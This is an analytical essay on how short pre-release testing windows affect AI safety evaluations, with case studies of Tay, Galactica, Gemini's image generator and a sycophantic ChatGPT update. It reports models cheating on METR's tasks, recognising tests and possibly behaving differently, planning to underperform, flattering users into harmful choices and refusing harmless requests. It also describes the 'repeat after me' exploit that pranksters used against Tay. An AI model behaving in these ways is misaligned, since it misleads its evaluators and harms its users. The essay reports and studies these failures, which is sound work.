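Since late 2024, most of these testing periods have lasted one to two weeks, with no clear trend. The table includes only periods whose length was disclosed, and it mixes testers who do different work. Some testers had longer, such as Microsoft's red team, which spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's main investor and therefore not independent.

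All the periods in the table are shorter than the European norm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. If 20 days is the time testers need, the measure of time pressure from software research gives

pressure = (20 − 3) / 20 = 0.85

for the UK institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6. An ordinary working week comes out at 0.75 and two weeks at 0.5. These numbers are rough, because the code's figure is a general norm and not the institute's own estimate for that model. A small update might need much less than 20 days.

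*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in one to three weeks, outside testers can try basic prompts, run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. But they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat tests that fail for technical reasons. Short testing periods are therefore best for finding faults that testers already know how to look for.

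Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this in its system card, but it released the model without the assessment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was now releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers "only days". He thought he would probably have supported the release if someone had tested the model properly.

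Longer access also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that company staff have to supervise it and that it may delay the launch. If testers get a model four weeks early, it may also change so much before release that their findings no longer apply. The company could freeze the model for those four weeks, but it would then be launching a month-old model against competitors who had kept improving theirs. In practice, giving testers both a long period and the final version means launching later.

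Outside testers have little power over how much time they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that they rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch and that they depend on the developer's discretion. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a company can stop cooperating with the UK AI Security Institute at any time, and no one has to tell Parliament or the public. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic gave the institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic was limiting the model to selected American organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The stated reason was security, not a deadline, but the institute still lost the chance for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

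Frequent releases may also lead outside evaluators to skip some models. METR lists its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and then no OpenAI model until GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in between.

METR has begun to examine whole companies, in exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an assessment that METR piloted inside a developer that March. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers. These assessments and audits are harder to shorten for a launch date because they don't have to finish before a particular product comes out. For the same reason, they may miss a fault in a model that is about to be released.

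### How many conversations it takes to find a fault

The effect of lost time depends partly on how rare a fault is. Take an illustrative example, with figures that describe no real product. A fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations. If testers hold n conversations that resemble ordinary use, then

chance of missing the fault = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Test conversations | Chance of missing the fault |
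|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the public holds 500 million conversations a week, the fault will appear about 50,000 times in the first week.

Suppose 25 people do the testing by hand and each conversation takes ten minutes. In a 40-hour week they can hold 6,000 conversations, so they need five weeks to reach 30,000. If the company moves the launch to an earlier date and leaves them one week, their chance of missing the fault rises from 5% to 55%. The shortened test still has the same name and may well find no fault, but that result is much weaker evidence that the fault is absent.

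Real testers can do better than this because they don't choose conversations at random. OpenAI figures reported by TechCrunch in 2025 showed that more than a million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about one in 800, talked to it about suicide each week. A random sample of 1,000 users might include one or two of them, but testers can make every test conversation about suicide. If the fault in the example is a hundred times more common in such conversations, 300 of them give the same 95% chance of finding it, and the 25 testers could hold that many in two hours.

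A well-chosen test can make up for much of the lost time if it covers the right subject and has enough prompts. In the o3 system card, one category of extremist content had only 30 prompts, and o4-mini answered 28 of them acceptably. If a model fails on one such prompt in a hundred, a test of that size has a 74% chance of missing the problem. Writing more prompts takes much less than five weeks of work.

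A single strange answer can look like a fluke, particularly to people trying to meet a deadline. Testers need to reproduce the fault, find out what triggers it and estimate how often it happens before they can make a convincing case for delay.

### What automation changes

OpenAI's main defence of its shorter tests in 2025 was that it had automated much of the work. Automation does make it possible to run many tests in a short time. A system that runs 1,000 one-minute test conversations at once will finish 30,000 in half an hour.

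Automated tests can also do more than send a list of questions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. One model ran the test by playing the user and inventing the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model refused, the model running the test could go back and try a different approach. Another model then looked for signs of sabotage in the transcripts. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found that every one was a false alarm.

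METR had a better result when it used an AI monitor to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 test runs, and reviewers decided that 14 of them were cheating. Reading 27 runs closely instead of 385 saved the reviewers a lot of time. Without their review, METR would have wrongly counted the other 13 as cheating.

In the illustrative example, about three of the 30,000 automated conversations would contain the fault. If the AI grader wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, reviewers would have to find those three among about 300 false alarms. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours, which a small team could do in a week, so a short test would be much more effective with automation than by hand. The grader could also miss the fault. A monitor that METR tested caught 79% of artificial examples of a model planning to underperform.

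Relying on one model to test another has a further weakness if both come from the same company, because they might share a blind spot that repeating the test would not reveal. Mowshowitz objected that most of the evidence in the Opus 4.6 system card came from Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Souly and colleagues found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned first. To make their scenarios more convincing, they had to study and imitate a real coding assistant. This preparation takes skilled people, though testers can do some of it before a new model arrives.

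In June 2026, METR (2026) couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, despite unusually good access that included the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning. METR estimates the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Another week with the same tasks would probably not have helped, because METR needed tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on, and those take time to build.

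Fixing a fault also takes time, because engineers have to retrain the model or add a safeguard and then test the new version in case the repair broke something else. A company that finishes testing the day before launch has no time to fix any faults it finds, so it must either delay or launch anyway. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o offered a third option, launching an earlier, tested version, but only because that version was good enough to sell.

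Some faults appear only after long use. OpenAI's July post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, added monitoring and then restored limited access. More computers would not have helped staff find the failures much sooner. They can run many tasks at once, but a task that takes a model a week still takes a week to observe.

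A company that needs more time for safety testing has to move the launch date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 because it feared hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. Recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already led experts to question both companies' practices. OpenAI's leaders had faced no comparable scrutiny in May 2024, and the employees who complained about that schedule expected the model being tested to pass anyway.

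## Failures that pre-launch tests did not look for

More time for testing helps only if testers use it to run tests that would reveal the problem. To blame a deadline for a failed launch, an investigator has to show that someone planned the relevant test and dropped it, or would probably have thought of it with a few more weeks.

A company may have a record of the tests it skipped but not of those nobody thought of, which outsiders have to infer from the tests it did run. There is enough detail to try this for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Meta's science model Galactica and the image generator in Google's Gemini, all of which were withdrawn.

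### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay wrote like a young person, and Microsoft expected it to improve by talking to people. Pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, set out to make it offensive, and Tay was soon posting that Hitler was right and feminism was a disease. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study.

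Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, published a short review that Friday, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Microsoft opened Tay to a larger audience once it "got comfortable" with the chatbot's behavior. Lee said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

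Fortune (2016) pointed out that he did not say what the oversight was. The most likely candidate is Tay's "repeat after me" function, which let a user dictate a sentence for Tay to post. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) argued that Microsoft must have known that encouraging repetition was dangerous.

If this function was the weakness, lack of time is a poor explanation for why Microsoft missed it, because a tester who wondered how a hostile user might exploit it could have found out in a minute. A better explanation is the purpose of the stress tests, which Lee wrote was specifically "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". People who agree to take part in a user study mostly behave like customers, and even a diverse group may include no one who tries to make a chatbot praise Hitler. Another month of testing with the same kind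 of people would mainly have taught Microsoft more about whether they enjoyed talking to Tay.

Lee concluded that Microsoft would have to keep testing with large groups, sometimes in public. Engadget called this partly an excuse, though it agreed that software like Tay needs contact with the public to succeed. A public trial attracts attackers whom no user study would recruit, but Microsoft could also have asked a few people to attack Tay in private, as red teams do, which would have taken only days.

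### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. The public demo lasted three days. Vice reported that scientists quickly found the model wrote convincing falsehoods and cited papers that did not exist, sometimes under the names of real researchers.

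In a two-sentence public explanation, Meta thanked people for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now" and noted that researchers could still get the models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Meta seems never to have published a post-incident review, so the evidence comes from the original research paper and what staff said later.

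*Galactica* (2022) shows that the team had run several standard tests. One measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in each of 1,508 pairs. An unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, compared with 69.5% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Galactica also produced less abusive text than the models the team compared it with.

Galactica did much worse on truthfulness, choosing the true answer to 26% of 817 questions about subjects such as health and law. The team published this result, which was better than OPT's 21%, but conceded that "absolute performance is still low". It listed a way of verifying the model's output as future work and called this critical for production applications.

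Ross Taylor, who led the research, gave a more candid account a year later in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He said the team was "overstretched", with eight people, about a tenth as many as comparable teams. It had released a demo "without checks", using the base model, which lacked the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The team had put four warnings about false statements on the demo and knew what critics might say, but "lost sight of the obvious in the workload".

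Taylor added a technical detail in August 2024, in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said the model was good at citing papers, but for the demo the team had raised its "temperature" to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest next word. Raising it made Galactica's prose better and its citations worse. If p is the probability the model originally gives to an option and T is the temperature, then

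new probability is proportional to p^(1/T)

Suppose, to simplify, that the model chooses among three papers to cite. It gives the right one a probability of 60% and the others 30% and 10%. At a temperature near zero it always picks the right paper. At 0.7 it picks a wrong one about 31% of the time. So the team's good experience with citations did not carry over to the demo. The team would probably have found the problem if they had spent an afternoon asking the finished demo for references.

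Galactica is thus a third kind of case, in which the team foresaw a fault but ran no check that could stop the launch over it. (OpenAI had a similar gap in 2025, when it had no launch test for sycophancy.) Haste seems to have contributed. Taylor told Lambert that "we didn't want to be second; we wanted to be first", and that the team thought a demo might be premature but would quickly show how people used the model. Nobody has reported that a manager set a deadline, and Taylor said language models were not a priority for Meta at the time. The urgency seems to have come from eight people who thought they were racing OpenAI.

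Taylor has little to gain by admitting that his own team skipped checks, so his account is fairly strong evidence. He also thinks the criticism was overblown and doubts that a better model would have helped, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 US election. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica, also produced false information, and became one of the fastest-growing services ever. But OpenAI had not presented ChatGPT as a tool for scientists, who have more reason than most users to care whether references are real.

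Meta and Taylor gave conflicting accounts of what Galactica was for. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that it was "absolutely a research project" and that Meta had never intended people to write papers with it. Taylor said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau said Meta withdrew the demo so that people would not be misled into using it, and had since learned to publish a responsible-use guide with its models. Taylor said that the true reasons for the withdrawal would astonish people, but that he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

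One of Galactica's faults came from a safeguard. Vice reported that searches for "racism", "queer theory" and "AIDS" returned nothing, and Taylor later confirmed that the team had added a word filter, which also blocked harmless uses of the words. Three months before Galactica, Meta had released BlenderBot, a chatbot that made offensive and untrue statements. The team may have added the filter to avoid a repeat, although nobody at Meta has said so. Tests for offensive output would not have revealed that a scientific tool could not discuss AIDS.

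### Gemini's image generator

At the start of February 2024, Google began letting its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. On 21 February, social media users began to mock the results, which included pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, Fortune (2024) reported. Others posted pictures of racially diverse Nazis and said that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day.

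Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's review, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), on 23 February. He named two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because, he explained, its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had, "over time", become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun to refuse harmless requests.

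Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. A common method is to add words to a user's request before the image model receives it. For example, the system adds "from diverse racial groups" to a request for football players. This works well for football players, but adding the same words to a request for German soldiers in 1943 produces historically inaccurate images.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this effect in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion. They could not include Gemini because Google had already stopped it from generating pictures of people. They compiled 756 groups of people from real historical events, used Wikipedia to establish each group's race or gender, and asked the models to draw them. Software then classified the faces in each picture. For race, the researchers counted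 how many of seven categories the picture correctly included or left out.

DALL-E 3 got 65% of these right with a plain request and 56% with an added phrase saying that anyone could belong to the group regardless of race. When the researchers also supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia, the figure rose to 69%. These numbers are rough because the software sometimes misjudges faces and the plain requests also did poorly. But they show that the added phrase can make historical pictures less accurate, and that an engineer who knows about the problem can reduce it without giving up variety.

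The second cause Google gave, Gemini's growing caution, is harder to date. If the change came after launch, or in the last weeks before it, testers who had finished earlier would have found nothing wrong. A team can watch for this by running the same harmless requests on every new version and counting the refusals. Raghavan did not say whether Google had done so.

Both faults were side effects of safeguards against the opposite faults in earlier image generators. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the tool to avoid familiar "traps", such as violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. The tuning for variety addressed earlier systems' tendency to draw doctors as men and nurses as women, which researchers had spent years documenting.

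### A gap across the industry

Meta and Adobe missed this too. A week after Google's pause, Meta's Imagine tool was still drawing Black popes and diverse groups of Founding Fathers, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). When Axios asked for professional American football players, the tool produced only women. Albergotti's *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (2024) found similar errors in Adobe's image tool in mid-March.

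Google, Meta and Adobe made the same mistake with different products launched at different times. A shared habit of thought explains the similarity better than three separate deadlines do, though all three companies may have been in a hurry. Meta's and Adobe's tools also kept making the errors after Gemini's had been widely reported, and by then both companies had had time to think of the problem.

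Academic tests had the same gap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that treated all groups alike. Only three both spelled out what they were measuring and required the model to recognise a real difference between groups. A developer could have scored well on most of these tests without learning anything about historical accuracy. The tests covered text rather than images, so they are indirect evidence about Gemini, but they show what specialists thought worth measuring.

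Wang and colleagues built a test that detects whether a model treats groups identically when it shouldn't, and whether it treats them differently when it shouldn't. Each of its eight parts has 1,000 questions where the right answer depends on the group involved and 1,000 where it doesn't. One question is about a shop with a rule against headwear. The model must choose which item the shop might refuse to let a job applicant wear, with a baseball cap, a hijab and neither as the options. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. Testing Gemini this way would have meant pairing every request for footballers, where a range of ethnicities makes sense, with one for medieval popes, where it doesn't.

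### What Google's reviewers wanted

Raghavan did not mention that staff who tested an uncensored version of the image model found serious problems before the launch, as Wired reported in its 2025 account of Google's race to catch up with OpenAI. One former employee told Wired that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people, and that the testers had asked for more time to fix such faults. According to Android Authority's summary, they also urged the product team to block images of people altogether because they feared insensitive portrayals.

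A refused request for more time is one of the strongest signs of schedule pressure. The evidence that Google refused one comes from former employees who spoke a year later, after the launch had become notorious, and it does not include the messages in which they asked. If they are right, Google may well have rushed the image generator. But they wanted more time to fix racial stereotyping, while the public complained that the generator overcorrected for it, a problem these testers had not raised.

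More time might even have made the fault worse. With another month to work on stereotypes, engineers could have strengthened the tuning for variety. Testers would have judged the results by how well the stereotypes had disappeared, so they might have counted a picture of a diverse group of senators from the 1800s as an improvement.

Deadline pressure may also have contributed to the failure. Android Authority suggests that Google overcorrected after the testers' feedback. If engineers added or strengthened the tuning late, in response to complaints, they may have had little time to check the new version for side effects. Such checks are routine and don't require anyone to foresee the particular fault. No public source gives the date of the tuning, so this remains a guess.

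Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a simpler explanation at an event in March 2024. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Raghavan had promised that the feature would undergo "extensive testing" before it returned, which also implies that the earlier testing fell short. Neither man said whether the tests had been too brief or too narrow.

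Neither Raghavan's review nor Lee's review of Tay mentions a deadline. Both men wrote within about a day of the withdrawal, when a company can usually say what its product did but may not yet know what led to the launch. Both also described faults in the product rather than decisions by managers. The omission is therefore weak evidence that deadlines played no part. Raghavan's account of the tuning can be accurate even if the testers had asked for more time.

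### Who gets to try the product

The deadline could still be to blame for failures that the planned tests missed. With a few more weeks, a company can bring in more people, and some of them will use the product in ways nobody planned. This argument is a good one in Gemini's case because finding the fault took no expertise. Anyone who asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers was likely to see it.

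If one tester in 200 would think to ask for a historical scene, the chance that at least one person in a group asks is about 5% for ten testers and more than 99% for a thousand. Giving the same ten testers another month raises their chance only if they try new things.

The number and variety of testers matter more for finding these failures than the number of days spent testing, and a company can widen access quickly. Google had shown this a year earlier with Bard, which about 80,000 people helped to test. If staff had used the image generator as widely for a few hours, they would very probably have produced some odd historical pictures of people. If only a small group tried it before launch, Google could have opened the finished version to more employees in the last few days, with little or no delay.

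The public record also gives some support for a longer trial. The outcry began nearly three weeks after launch, even though anyone with access to the feature could have found the fault on the first day. Some users probably noticed it earlier but ignored it, or complained without attracting attention. A small trial group might also have taken weeks to report the problem, particularly if Google had asked the group about picture quality.

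Widening access would have helped less with Tay, because Microsoft had already recruited diverse users and needed testers who would try to abuse it. A handful of scientists would have been enough for Galactica if they had asked about their own fields and checked the references. Each company could have found the right testers within a few weeks, but it first had to decide that it needed them.

Google's reviewers had proposed launching the tool without pictures of people, which would have prevented the failure even if nobody had found the fault. No user could have made a Black Founding Father or a diverse group of Nazis, and Gemini could still have drawn dogs and landscapes. Google would have lost a popular feature, at least for a while, but it lost the feature anyway three weeks after launch and took six months to start bringing it back, with what Google's *New in Gemini* called "improved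 evaluation sets". The reviewers had asked for the block because they feared other insensitive portrayals of people, but it would have prevented these as well.

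## Launching over testers' doubts

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers, unlike Google's reviewers, noticed signs of the fault that later forced the company to withdraw a ChatGPT update. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began replacing it with an older version four days later. This launch decision is better documented than most because OpenAI published two reviews within about a week and The New York Times later interviewed many of the people involved.

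### How the update became sycophantic

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's second, longer review, published on 2 May, the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The feedback came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update added to the reward signals that score the model's answers during training. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions to test models that predict human preferences. The models often favoured a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake over a more accurate one.

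Until April, what OpenAI calls its "primary reward signal" had kept sycophancy in check. The company believes that the changes together weakened that signal's influence. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. Training adds up the reward signals for each, and

lead of the honest answer = score of the honest answer − score of the flattering answer

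Suppose the lead starts at 0.20 and each of three changes shifts it by 0.08 towards flattery.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Any one | 0.12 |
| Any two | 0.04 |
| All three | −0.04 |

When a team tests its own change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but the flattering answer scores higher once all three changes are combined. Training repeats this comparison many times, so even a small lead can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

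The effects of the real changes may not have simply added together. Memory, for instance, lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user, which could help it tailor answers to what that person wants to hear. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called its explanation an "early assessment", and the review includes no experiments that isolate the effect of any one change.

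The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said publicly that the first version of the prompt had unintended effects on the model's behaviour, according to Georgetown Law. Neither of OpenAI's reviews lists the prompt among the causes. OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the prompt, which is consistent with McLaughlin's explanation, but a new prompt can also mask a fault that comes from training.

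### The decision and the rollback

Because each change looked harmless alone, only tests of the combined model could reveal the fault. OpenAI ran several, and the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet added their work to the process.

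The A/B test also went well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers had made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The standout was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

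The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both largely measured how much users liked the model's answers. If users liked the answers partly because they were flattering, both training and the test favoured flattery.

The only bad sign came from the hands-on "vibe checks". Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision the review calls "the wrong call".

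The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

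Some replies during those days were more dangerous than silly praise. Georgetown Law collected users' reports that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and insisted that a user was a messenger from God. These are individual reports, but OpenAI acknowledged the wider pattern, writing that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have received such replies even if they were rare.

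### How the accounts differ

OpenAI's first review, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out at the end of April. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention the testers' doubts, the A/B test or the lack of a test for sycophancy, so a reader could easily have concluded that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything before the launch. The second review corrected that impression a few days later.

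The Times investigation followed in November. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's permission and others anonymously.

| Question | First review, late April | Second review, 2 May | Employees' accounts, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model flatter people? | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
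| Why did OpenAI launch this version? | No explanation | Users in the A/B test liked it | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| What did testers think? | No information | Some said it felt slightly off | The team in charge of tone found it off and too eager to validate users |
| What replaced it? | An earlier version with "more balanced behavior" | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | A March version that was also sycophantic |

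OpenAI admitted in its second review that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that it sided with the trial users, who liked the update, over some testers, who did not. These facts are unusually well established for this field, because the admission went against OpenAI's own interest and employees later confirmed it.

OpenAI described the testers' findings more mildly, writing that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

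The testers may have discussed sycophancy on Slack but recorded only a vaguer complaint in the formal test. The channel may also have been about GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI says it had discussed the model's sycophancy "for a while". The investigation doesn't specify when the team created the channel. The discrepancy matters because managers can more easily dismiss a vague feeling about tone than a named fault. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

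Some later summaries exaggerate the team's objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team "warned against the release". In the Times article, one team member said HH had felt off to the team, and three employees described the Slack channel, but the article doesn't report that anyone asked OpenAI to delay or cancel the launch.

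The company's review also describes what the A/B test measured in milder terms. It says that users "liked" the model and lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests track, but never says that people came back more often. A person might return every day because ChatGPT solves their problems or because it praises them, and the return rate doesn't show which. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure to the Times, saying that people's return shows "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

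The rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that both reviews describe as more balanced. GG was more balanced than HH, but it was still sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

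The company had also received a warning in March, before HH existed. Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress. Neither review mentions the emails.

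The reviews also do not say who approved the launch. The second one says "we decided", which fits the blameless style of software postmortems. The Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but does not say who made the final decision. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had been accountable for authorising the release.

### Pressure to grow

OpenAI's reviews don't mention a deadline for the update. The Times, which had more than 40 sources, doesn't report one either, and that is better evidence that there was none than OpenAI's omission. A deadline may still have existed without anyone mentioning it, because the reporters were mainly investigating how ChatGPT had affected vulnerable users.

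OpenAI was rushing other products that spring. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing time. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI also launched its research tool Deep Research in February and GPT-4.1 in April without first publishing a safety report on either. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI also rushed HH, but none of the evidence is about HH itself.

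Growth pressure explains the decision better than deadline pressure does, because an extra month would probably not have changed which version users preferred. In early 2023, Turley had brought in an outside firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, so the company had a motive to choose the version users preferred.

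In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This came six months after HH, so it is only indirect evidence of similar pressure in April. But it shows how growth pressure can turn into schedule pressure, because a growth target with a deadline gives teams a reason to launch before that deadline.

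The role of growth pressure is still an inference. OpenAI compared return rates only after ruling out versions that did worse on intelligence and safety, and nobody has published a message in which a manager says to launch HH because people will use it more. The managers may have believed that the version users preferred was the better product.

Delaying the launch by a month might have given staff time to finish a usable test for sycophancy. According to the Times, they were already working on such tests, and OpenAI decided to speed up that work after the rollback. For the test to help, though, OpenAI would also have had to let a bad result block the launch. A delay would also have allowed a longer A/B test, which might have shown whether people grew tired of the flattery.

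But a longer trial could have made HH look even better. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people in the autumn of 2024. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, the return rate can rise while some users do badly.

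### Weighing a number against a judgement

An A/B test has the advantage of size. It can draw on thousands of people who use the product for their own purposes, whereas a handful of expert testers may share tastes that the public doesn't. Yet a large test can be precise about the wrong thing. Its result has three parts:

measured gain = real benefit + bias + random error

Adding more users reduces the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n users, but it doesn't reduce the bias. If flattery alone brings back an extra two people in every hundred, a test with a million users will measure those two percentage points precisely but still count them as a gain.

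An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. When OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and the average would barely change even if the new version made all seven worse.

Expert testers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But they also raise false alarms, and a company that stopped for every doubt might never release anything. Whether to stop a launch depends on how often the testers' doubts turn out to be right.

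As an invented example, suppose that ten of 100 updates have a serious personality fault. Testers say that eight of those ten feel off, but they say the same about 18 of the 90 sound updates, so only eight of the 26 they flag, or about 31%, are faulty. On these figures, holding back a flagged update makes sense if a bad launch does more than about three times as much harm as a delay. That is very likely true for a product with 500 million weekly users and a delay of a week or two.

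A good A/B result should reassure the company only if faulty updates are less likely to get one. That is true of many faults, since people dislike rude or useless answers. With flattery, it may be the other way round. Suppose 90% of the faulty updates please users, compared with 60% of the sound ones. Then

chance of a fault = (8 × 0.9) / (8 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.6) = 40%

The good result raises the chance of a fault from 31% to 40%. OpenAI discounted the testers' doubts because of the A/B test, but for this kind of fault, the good result may have been a reason to take them more seriously.

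In April 2025, OpenAI could not have worked out how often its testers were right, because it had released only five major updates of this kind in a year, but it could still have expressed their doubts as a number.

Testers who find a model too eager to please can write 100 bad business ideas, give them to the old and new versions, and count how many each one praises. If the old version praised 20 and the new one 45, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A small team could do this in a day or two. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used.

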